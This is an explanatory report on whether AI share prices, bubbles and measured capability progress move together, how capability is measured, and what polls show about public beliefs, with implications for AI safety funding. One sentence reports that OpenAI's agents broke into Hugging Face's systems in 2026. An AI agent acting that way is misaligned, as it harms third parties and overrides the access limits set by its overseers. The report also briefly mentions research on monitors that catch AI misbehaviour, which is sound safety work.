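# AI hype, AI progress and money for AI safety: what the public and policymakers believe, and what follows from it

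## What hype, bubbles and frontier progress mean, and where safety money comes from

AI safety is the field of research, testing and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Private donors, governments and AI companies fund it, and how much they are willing to spend may depend on what people believe about AI. Those beliefs draw on news about money, such as share prices, funding rounds and the cost of data centres, and on news about what AI systems can do. People easily confuse the two, because a record share price and a record test score can both suggest that AI is doing well. They may then wrongly take a market fall as proof that the technology has stalled, or an impressive new model as proof that the companies are worth their price. Finding out whether voters and politicians reason this way, and whether it changes what anyone spends on safety,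 requires evidence and clearly defined terms.

### Hype, valuations and bubbles

Hype means claims or expectations about a technology that go beyond the evidence available when people make them. Whether a forecast was hype therefore doesn't depend on whether it comes true. Hype has no unit of measurement, but it can be tested for by comparing a claim with the data available when it was made.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared influential forecasts of how long a task AI systems could soon complete unaided with data that OpenAI and Google have since released on how their own staff use AI. In real work the systems managed much shorter tasks than the forecasts implied, and the gap was widening. The forecasts were too high, but they were not quite hype, because, as Naam points out, the forecasters did not have this data when they wrote. That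 reason would not apply to someone who repeated the same numbers today. Forecasts can also be too low. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outside investigators later put the factor at about two for one leading company.

A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company. For a listed company, it is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. For a private company, analysts usually do the same calculation with the share price from the latest funding round. Either way, a few trades can set the valuation of the whole company. When SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, listed in June 2026, its shares soared and then stood about 35 per cent lower a month later. One analyst quoted by Investing News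 Network (2026) attributed this volatility partly to how few shares the company had sold.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers' payments are decent evidence that a product is useful, but not enough to establish whether the company's shares are worth their price, because that depends on profits that may be many years away.

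A bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what later profits justify, followed by a large fall. Those profits are unknown while prices are rising, so economists can only give odds that a bubble exists. In a podcast discussion, Hendrix (2025), *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, Ryan Cummings of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research called an AI bubble much more likely than not. He thought the revenue from AI was real but too small compared with what investors had already paid for. His figures date from November 2025, and revenue has grown a great deal since.

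Another way to give odds is to look for the conditions in which earlier bubbles formed. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland compared 58 technology booms and picked out four:

- uncertainty about how the technology will make money;
- "pure plays", meaning companies whose fate hangs on that technology alone;
- inexperienced investors who can easily buy in;
- a shared story that persuades many kinds of investor at once.

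The journalist Brian Merchant, who went through the list with Goldfarb, told Hendrix that AI met all four criteria, most strongly the uncertainty and the shared story. The checklist describes conditions in which a bubble can form, but it doesn't predict when one will occur or measure how good the technology is. Two of the closest parallels Merchant found were radio and aviation in the 1920s, both of which proved useful.

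An AI crash is a large and lasting fall in AI companies' valuations and in investment. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI after it fails to meet expectations. Historians disagree about how extensive past AI winters were.

### Measuring what AI systems can do

Frontier progress means measured gains in what the most capable AI systems can do, regardless of how much money they make. The basic tool for measuring it is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Soon after researchers publish a benchmark, models answer nearly everything in it correctly, and its scores no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Each replacement has its own scale, so nobody can draw a long trend line through successive benchmarks, as the newsletter Second Thoughts explained in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

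The research institute Epoch AI avoids this problem with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. The points have no natural unit, so the useful measure is how fast the best score rises. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several curves to four capability measures and tested which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before they answer.

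METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses human working time as its scale. Its researchers assemble software tasks that range from a few seconds' work to many hours', record how long skilled people need for each, and then set the AI systems the same tasks. For each system they fit a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success drops off as tasks lengthen, and h is the system's "50% time horizon". When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half. A one-hour horizon therefore means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It does not mean that the system can work for an hour, or replace an hour of anybody's day.

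METR initially found that AI systems' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, had doubled about every seven months over six years, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Later measurements put the doubling time closer to four months. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (May 2026) put the best systems' horizons at eight hours or more, up from a few minutes in 2023, and argued that a policymaker with time for only one indicator should follow this one.

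That advice needs qualifying because the formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption when reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

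The task collection also limits how capable a system METR can measure reliably. METR needs failures to fix the curve's position, so when a system passes almost every task, METR has to estimate a point beyond its own data. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's response, a revised collection with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of the title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

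The largest doubt is whether progress on tidy tasks carries over to ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (2026), published by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, gives figures on how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. It estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13. So inside OpenAI, agents fail more often than not on work of a length that METR's chart suggests they should handle comfortably. Their success also varies by type of work, with rates of 79 per cent at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. But success rates for both task lengths rose steeply in seven months. OpenAI's figures therefore show the same upward trend as the benchmarks,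 at a lower level than the benchmarks imply.

### Why "bubble" and "fast progress" can both be true

Price and progress are separate questions, and they give four combinations.

| | Later earnings justified the price | Later earnings did not justify the price |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology advancing fast** | Apple after the first iPhone in 2007: shares and profits both multiplied | Internet companies in early 2000: share prices collapsed while internet use kept growing |
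| **Technology advancing slowly** | A water company: steady bills, steady shares, much the same pipes | American houses in 2006: prices fell steeply while building methods barely changed |

The internet in 2000 is the case that matters most for AI. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy in technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Over the same period, connections got faster and more households went online. People who had called the market a bubble were right, and so were people who had said the internet would change commerce. Cummings takes a similar view of AI. In the conversation with Hendrix, he described real productivity gains in his own programming but still thought the prices were too high.

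The rows and columns are partly linked. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, many of the profits that investors expect would never arrive, and the right-hand column would become more likely. A fall in prices is therefore some evidence about the technology, but it is weak because prices also fall for reasons such as interest rates, debt or competition. An observer can check the rows now by testing the systems, but can't check the columns until the profits arrive or fail to.

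### The position in early December 2026

Measures of AI capability pointed to continued fast progress, but it was uncertain how much faster that progress had become. Epoch AI's index had risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's in-house version by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR's revised time-horizon chart still showed exponential growth on some tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after 11 weeks with internal data at Anthropic, the developer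 of the Claude models. It judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own help with the research probably accounted for most of the gain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also warned, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger.

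AI shares had a rougher year. They repeatedly fell sharply and recovered quickly, Investing News Network reported on 1 December. The Nasdaq Composite dropped into a correction (a fall of at least 10 per cent from its peak) by the end of March, reached new records by May, and fell again over the summer. Several falls followed good technical news. A Google method for running models with far less memory set off selling of memory-chip shares, and further declines followed the release of a cheaper model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July. Other falls had more to do with debt and rising interest rates than with doubt about demand. The year's sharpest swings came in November, the month of Anthropic's stock-market listing, the largest on record, but a rebound had begun by the end of the month. None of this yet met the definition of an AI crash.

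Anyone can look up a share price, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence for faster research at Anthropic, because the company had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster. The speed-up also depends on models that Anthropic has not released, and thezvi concedes that from public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. A legislator who follows only the products on sale and the financial news could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even with sound reasoning.

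### Safety money and the two routes to it

AI safety funding is money for research, testing and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes examples of this work: assessments of how likely companies are to lose control of their systems, measurements of the abilities that would make that possible, and studies of how well automated monitors catch misbehaviour.

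No single source records total funding for AI safety, so researchers add up grants to nonprofits and universities, government bodies' budgets, and whatever companies disclose about their own safety teams. A tally of grants would miss the free model access and computing credits that METR accepts from AI companies, though it takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page. OpenAI reports its safety effort in weeks of staff time and doesn't give a spending figure. Organizations can also have trouble turning money into work. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised, according to Business Standard.

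Beliefs about AI could affect safety funding in two ways. On the political route, what voters and officials believe changes laws and government budgets, which then raise or lower spending on safety. On the wealth route, what investors believe changes AI valuations and therefore the fortunes of donors, who then give more or less. The wealth route needs only investors to change their minds, so it could operate without any change in public opinion.

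Suppose AI share prices halve. If private grants shrink the next year while government budgets hold, the wealth route is the more likely explanation. If ministers announce that AI was overblown and close a testing institute, the political route is at work. Real cases will be harder to classify, because a market fall, a new model and a safety scare can all happen in the same month.

Evidence for the political route has to establish three things. The first is that opinion changed. The best tool for this is an event study, which compares answers to the same question just before and just after a dated event such as a model release or a market fall. The second is that a vote, a bill or a budget line plausibly followed from the change, ideally in places where opinion changed and not in places where it didn't. The third is that the money went to safety, since much of AI politics is about other things.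 Investing News Network reports that the AI issues at the centre of campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 were data centres' use of power and water and the effect on household bills. A law that slows data-centre construction may matter a good deal, but it doesn't fund safety research.

The evidence for the wealth route is financial and starts with exposure, the share of a funder's wealth that rises and falls with AI valuations. If the route is real, highly exposed funders should change their giving after valuations change, and funders with little exposure should not. The response may lag because shares can't fund anything until the owner sells or donates them, and insiders often can't sell until some months after a listing.

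Some changes in safety effort will fit neither route. Staff time on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. The growth sped up after July, when the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fear of regulators or customers may have contributed, but the simplest explanation is that the company had an accident and put more people on preventing another.

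## Why share prices and technical progress can move apart

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Investors pay less today for a profit that will arrive later, because they could earn interest in the meantime and because the profit may never come. Economists call this reduction discounting. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, $108 due in a year is worth $100 today. In theory, a company's value is the sum of its future profits, each discounted for the years until it arrives.

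If profits grow at a steady rate for ever, that endless sum reduces to a short formula, known as the growing perpetuity:

V = profit / (r − g)

Here V is the company's value today, profit is next year's profit (assuming all of it goes to shareholders), r is the yearly discount rate and g is the yearly growth rate of profit. The formula works only if r is larger than g. The discount rate is the interest rate on a safe loan plus the extra return investors demand for taking a risk. The formula has no term for how capable the technology is, so better AI raises the company's value only if it raises profit, raises the growth rate or lowers the discount rate.

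The table uses the example of a company that investors expect to earn $10 billion next year, with r at 8 per cent and g at 5 per cent. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest the same.

| What changes | Calculation | Value ($bn) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 / (0.08 − 0.05) | 333 | |
| The discount rate rises to 9% | 10 / (0.09 − 0.05) | 250 | −25% |
| Competition halves profit | 5 / (0.08 − 0.05) | 167 | −50% |
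| Investors expect growth of 4% | 10 / (0.08 − 0.04) | 250 | −25% |
| New rules delay every profit by two years | 333 / 1.08² | 286 | −14% |

Raising the discount rate by one percentage point cuts the company's value by a quarter, though its products stay the same. The competition row could describe a period of rapid improvement in which several companies build better models, undercut one another's prices and pass most of the gain to customers. Even if the better models also raised profit growth to 6 per cent, the company would be worth only $250 billion.

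Values swing this much because they depend mostly on profits far in the future. In the first row, about three-quarters of the $333 billion comes from profits more than ten years away.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, found signs of optimism about both growth and risk in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. Share prices of the largest American companies implied long-term earnings growth well above recent experience, and often above what technology companies had achieved in their short histories. Investors also accepted much less extra return for risk than before the pandemic. Some of the rise in share prices therefore came from a fall in r, the return investors require, and that part of the rise could reverse without any bad news about AI.

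### Competition, regulation and debt

The five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run giant cloud-computing networks, are set to spend more than a trillion dollars on AI over 2025 and 2026, according to the BIS. *The AI investment race*, a July 2026 paper by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models this spending as a contest. Every company's investment advances the technology, but a few winners collect most of the profit, so each company spends heavily to be among them. Based on company accounts and deal data, the model puts total investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if customers buy little more when prices fall. Both estimates depend on the winner-takes-most assumption, and the incentive to overspend would be weaker if many AI companies could prosper. But if Rungcharoenkitkul is right, the same spending speeds up the technology and lowers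 the return to shareholders.

He also doubts that building more makes the boom safer. The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* quotes him as writing, "The more capacity the sector builds, the higher the productivity bar it must clear."

Expected regulation can lower share prices before any law passes, because investors anticipate lower or later profits. AI shares fell in November 2026 after American elections raised fears of tougher rules on AI and data centres, according to Head Topics' *AI stocks tumble worldwide as US midterm results spark regulation fears*. A drop in September is a bigger problem for anyone who treats share prices as a measure of progress. The Standard's *BIS says global market AI momentum showing signs of vulnerability* reported that AI shares fell sharply after the heads of several AI companies warned that development needed to slow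 down to prevent threats to humanity. If the warning caused the drop, prices fell because of concern that the technology was advancing too fast.

Debt makes such falls larger. Lenders have first claim on a company's money, and shareholders own what remains. Suppose the $333 billion company owes $200 billion, which leaves its shares worth $133 billion. If the business then loses a quarter of its value, the debt is still $200 billion and the shares are worth about $50 billion, a fall of more than 60 per cent. Someone who saw only the share price would badly overestimate how much value the business had lost, let alone any setback to its technology.

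AI companies have moved quickly towards this position. The hyperscalers' spending commitments are outpacing their earnings, and some now borrow to cover the gap. Some of this is what *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the BIS's quarterly review, calls "shadow borrowing", in which obligations that work like debt sit mostly outside the companies' own balance sheets. An earlier BIS bulletin, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), noted that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets implied about the same industry. Part of that difference is natural, since lenders gain nothing extra from spectacular success and worry mainly about failure. Even so, two groups of professional investors can price the same technology very differently.

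### AI companies that invest in one another

The BIS uses the term circular financing for deals in which a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI developer or smaller cloud company, and that company commits to buying chips or computing power for years ahead. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and SpaceX, all of which use its chips, as the German broadcaster DW reported. It has also invested in the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius, from which it rents computing capacity.

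This can inflate a valuation. In a made-up example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If investors assume the $6 billion is a lasting profit that will grow at 5 per cent a year, it is worth $200 billion under the perpetuity formula.

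How common such deals are depends on how they are measured. Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* summarises a BIS bulletin that identified 972 relationships between AI companies from 2021 to 2025. By value, 28.7 per cent of AI companies' investment deals were in other AI companies, while 55.2 per cent of the investment AI companies received came from other AI companies. Circular deals, in which the companies also traded with each other, tended to be larger, making up only about 16 per cent of deals by number but about 46 per cent by value.

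These figures do not show that the revenue is fake. A supplier often knows better than a bank whether a customer is using what it buys and can pay for it, so supplier finance can be sensible when outside lenders are wary. The developer may also resell the computing power to customers who pay with their own money, which brings outside money into the circle. The arrangement becomes a problem when outside investors pull back. A developer whose valuation drops will find it harder to raise funds, so it orders fewer chips. The chip maker's profit then falls, along with the value of its stake in the developer, and it has less to invest in the next developer. Share prices can fall a long way in this manner even if every model works as well as it did before.

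### Do investors expect AI to transform the economy?

Share prices mix beliefs about profits with beliefs about discount rates, so economists who want to know whether investors expect transformative AI have turned to government bonds. Transformative AI here means AI that greatly changes living standards, for example by speeding up growth or by threatening human survival. A government bond pays a fixed sum, which removes profits from the question. In a simplified version of the standard theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

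R ≈ ρ + p + γc − u

where ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of an event after which money no longer matters, c is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer, and u reflects saving against uncertainty. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With γ at 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points.

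In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time or were badly wrong. A later version of their work found that countries with higher expected and actual growth tended to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier studies, many of them using shorter-term rates, had found a modest or even negative relationship.

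The link between growth and interest rates is disputed, and theory alone doesn't settle which way AI should move rates. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), the economics blog Marginal Revolution objected that growth comes in different kinds. If it brings new kinds of goods, people may still value an extra dollar highly when they are rich, and rates need not rise. Competition for wealth could also raise rates, whatever happens to growth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a model in which households' shares of future AI labour depend on their wealth when the technology arrives, so they compete to build wealth beforehand, and this raises interest rates. A year later Maresca published another model in which AI raises growth and lowers the safe interest rate.

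*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) compares yields on American government bonds before and after major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until it matures. The revised paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. After these releases, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

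To see whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They corrected for testing many bonds at once and found that random dates produced a change as extreme about 4 per cent of the time for windows of 15 trading days either side of a release, and about 13 per cent of the time for windows of 30. A second test, with weaker assumptions about release dates, gave 8 and 15 per cent.

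The pattern was clearer when the releases were split by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on the prediction website Metaculus moved closer or further away. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases for which it moved closer, but did not change significantly around the other 13. The result held when any single release was removed, although dropping certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant. The sample also contains less independent information than 30 releases would suggest, because 16 of them fell in 2025 and their windows overlap. With the longer windows, an average trading day that year fell within the windows of nearly four releases.

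Bond yields seem to fall in response to AI news, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that they would rise if investors expected faster growth. Marginal Revolution answered the question in the paper's title with "No" in 2025, since falling yields could mean that investors had lowered their expectations of growth. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because yields respond at all. Under their simplest model, each AI release would have cut expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the growth effect adds up to about 1.5 points, which they concede is surprisingly large.

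They discuss several other explanations, including that AI wealth may go to rich households that save most of it, or that AI may hurt the people who buy safe bonds while the economy as a whole grows. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest that faster growth would make American government debt safer. The price of insurance against a government default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against that idea.

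The result also depends on which models are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by the economist Daniel Björkegren, reproduced the fall in yields, but found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. When those releases were included, the cumulative effect was hard to distinguish from zero. The bond studies are therefore reasonable evidence that investors pay attention to AI releases, but they are a poor guide to what investors expect AI to do.

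In a secondary test, Andrews and Farboodi ran the same analysis on Nvidia's shares and on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found no clear pattern around either kind of release. One likely reason is that share prices already reflected the progress investors expected, so only surprises could move them.

### What a policymaker can infer from a price fall

A fall in AI shares should shift a policymaker's view of the technology a little. Suppose a minister puts the chance that AI progress has stalled at 10 per cent. Suppose also that AI shares fall sharply in 60 per cent of years with a stall and in 30 per cent of years without one. These numbers are invented, but they assume that a stall doubles the chance of a fall. After a sharp fall, the minister's estimate should rise to

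(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 18 per cent

A stall in AI progress has become more plausible but is still unlikely. New results from capability tests should change that estimate much more than share prices do, because the tests measure technical progress itself.

Which shares fell can also help a policymaker work out why. A rise in interest rates should hurt most companies whose profits are expected far in the future, including those outside AI. A cheap new model like the one the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 threatens rival developers and perhaps chip makers, but helps businesses that buy AI services. According to an executive at the bank OCBC, whose remarks Head Topics relayed from other news reports, limits on data centres hurt chip makers more than the big cloud companies, which may even have more cash left over if they build less. A stall in technical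 progress would hurt both developers and their suppliers, and should also lead to disappointing test scores and customers cancelling. If neither has happened, the policymaker has little reason to blame the technology.

A fall in share prices is better evidence about future AI capability than about present capability. AI companies use investors' money to buy the computing power that trains their next models, so a long funding shortage could slow progress that had been strong until then. The slowdown would come after the fall in prices, and the models already in use would remain as capable and as dangerous as before.

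## What the public believes: polls and survey experiments

In early 2026, most Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, and about half thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Someone who holds both views is treating investment and capability as separate matters. However, the two figures come from different polls, so they don't directly show how many people hold both views. Wording also matters, because people may answer a question about investment based on how they feel about AI companies.

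### Opinions about the boom

In a poll of Americans by *The Economist* and YouGov on 13–16 February 2026, 54 per cent thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22 per cent the right amount and 4 per cent too little (YouGov, 2026).

Many professional investors held a similar view three months earlier, when fund managers said in a Bank of America survey that companies were overinvesting (Lichtenberg, 2025, *For the first time in 20 years*).

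People who fear for their jobs may well say that companies are investing too much in AI without having any opinion on whether the investment will pay off. In the same YouGov poll, 63 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 45 per cent expected a mostly negative effect on the economy, against 16 per cent who expected a mostly positive one. The share of Americans who think AI companies are overvalued could therefore be a good deal lower than 54 per cent.

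Verasight, another polling company, asked 1,000 American adults between 22 December 2025 and 5 January 2026 whether they expected "the current boom in artificial intelligence (AI) to continue or crash" in 2026. 73.6 per cent answered "continue", 15.1 per cent "crash" and 11.3 per cent "not sure", with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points (Verasight, *74% of Americans expect the AI boom to continue*, 2026).

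The YouGov and Verasight results are compatible, because companies can overinvest for years before a crash. Someone who expected a crash in 2027 should have told Verasight that the boom would continue. Verasight also gave respondents no option for a slow decline, and left them to decide whether "boom" meant share prices, the building of data centres or the spread of chatbots. So the 74 per cent were not necessarily confident that the boom was sound.

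With a few weeks of 2026 left, the people who had answered "continue" in January looked right, but only just. On 24 November, Nvidia's shares fell 5.9 per cent, a day after rising 31.5 per cent, and Anthropic's fell below the $83 at which the company had first sold them the week before, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Falls 5.9%, Anthropic Drops Below IPO Price*. Few of those people can have expected such a volatile month, but it did not amount to a crash.

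How worried people seem about an AI bubble depends heavily on whether the pollster brings it up. When the news platform Haystack News asked directly, 55 per cent of more than 4,100 respondents said they were "very concerned", as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble*. Wilkins doesn't explain how Haystack chose its respondents. If most of them already followed such news, the large sample would not make the figure representative of the country.

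Interviewers for the University of Michigan's monthly consumer survey also record what people mention without prompting. In August, at least one respondent in ten brought up the economic effects of AI or data centres, mostly as a bad thing, according to Infobae's *Una encuesta de la Universidad de Michigan detectó ansiedad de los estadounidenses* (2026). That was a big change from a year earlier, and the survey's director, Joanne Hsu, called it remarkable in the University of Michigan's *What Americans are telling economists about AI, inflation and the economy* (2026).

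By early November, Hsu's team was hearing growing anxiety about an AI bubble, though it gave no percentage. People worried far more about the cost of living, and about 57 per cent volunteered that high prices had eroded their standard of living. Worries that people raise themselves probably predict their votes better than worries they agree to when asked, and by that measure the bubble was still a minor issue.

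Those interviews ended on 2 November, just before the American midterm elections and the market fall that followed. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Consumer Sentiment Improves More Than Previously Estimated November* (2026) reports the final November figures, which included later interviews. People with the largest shareholdings said their finances had worsened, which Hsu connected with AI-related turmoil in the stock market, while poorer households reported some improvement as petrol prices fell. A fall in AI shares directly affects a fairly small and wealthy part of the electorate, at least until it starts to cause job losses.

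### Opinions about the technology

Several American polls have asked about the speed of AI development, but not all asked the same question. The Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 adults on 19–23 March and asked whether AI was moving faster than, slower than or about as fast as they had expected (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 members of its national panel on 17–23 February whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The news agency AP and the research centre NORC asked a question much like Pew's, and Shorouk News reported the results in *استطلاع*.

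| Poll | Compared with | Faster / too fast | As expected / about right | Slower / too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What the respondent expected | 51% | 38% | 8% |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | What the respondent wants | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, in Shorouk News | What the respondent wants | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Only Quinnipiac's question is about what AI has done. The other two are about what people want it to do, and someone can want AI to slow down without being surprised by its progress. Quinnipiac's question has a weakness too, because the answer depends on what each person expected. Someone who paid no attention to AI until last year might find almost any progress surprising. Still, only 8 per cent thought AI had moved more slowly than they expected, so there is little sign that the public considers it a disappointment.

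Americans' opinion of AI relative to humans has risen only a little. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares surveys from 2023 and 2026 that asked whether AI performs various tasks better than people, worse or about as well. The share who thought AI was worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the people who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as a person. The share who thought AI was better rose only for helping students with homework, from 26 to 29 per cent.

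Over roughly the same three years, the length of software task that the best systems could complete on METR's tests grew from minutes to hours. The contrast is only limited evidence that the public has been slow to notice progress, because METR's tasks are very different from the ones the public rated. A system can get much better at programming without getting better at driving, and hardly anyone outside the software industry would see the improvement. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults used chatbots at all and about a quarter used them daily, so many people's ratings must rest on news reports or what others tell them.

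The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is especially useful because it surveyed mostly the same people twice, so changes in the results are unlikely to come from differences in who took part. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part both times.

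| Share of American adults | Feb–Mar 2026 | Jun–Jul 2026 | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Expect AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |

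Opposition to data centres rose by about 12 points in four months, while expectations of AI itself did not change by a statistically significant amount. So people can turn against the data centres that the AI boom pays for without changing their minds about the technology. Opponents' reasons are mostly practical. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 per cent of those who opposed a local data centre cited electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise.

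People also judge AI differently from one use to another, rather than simply liking or disliking it. In Annenberg's earlier wave, 57 per cent expected AI to be good for medical research over ten years and 16 per cent expected it to be bad. Of the same respondents, 19 per cent expected it to be good for the economy and 38 per cent expected it to be bad.

Individual opinions change more than the totals do. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept their position relative to everyone else. Many people must have changed their answers in opposite directions, so that the changes cancelled out in the totals. In an ordinary poll with new respondents each time, a change of two or three points after a model release or a market fall could easily be noise.

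*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of Swiss adults from before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The first surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, and the second surveyed 1,488 in July and August 2023. Respondents in both read the same definition of AI and then judged its use in seven kinds of decision. The share of answers that rated AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases.

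Swiss news coverage of AI surged during those 17 months, among other changes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of better technology. It is still evidence against the idea that people like AI more as it improves. In the Annenberg figures, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 per cent of non-users. That gap doesn't show that using AI improves people's view of it, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. Gallup found that Americans had become both more familiar with AI and more negative about it.

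### How many people hold both views?

Suppose a share a of the public holds one belief and a share b holds another. The share that holds both must lie between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

If 54 per cent of Americans think companies are investing too much, as YouGov found, and 51 per cent think AI is moving faster than expected, as Quinnipiac found, then anywhere from 5 to 51 per cent could hold both beliefs. In a group of 100 people with these opinions, 46 do not think companies are investing too much. Even if all 46 think AI is moving faster than expected, the other 5 of the 51 who think so must hold both views. At the other extreme, all 51 also think companies are investing too much.

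Even that range holds only if both polls accurately described the same population. YouGov questioned members of its own panel in February, and Quinnipiac telephoned a random sample in March. If each figure were three points too high, the minimum would be zero.

If people's opinions on investment and speed were unrelated, about 28 per cent would give both answers, which is the product of the two shares. But the opinions are probably related. People who are anxious about AI may be more inclined to give both answers, which would push the true figure above 28 per cent.

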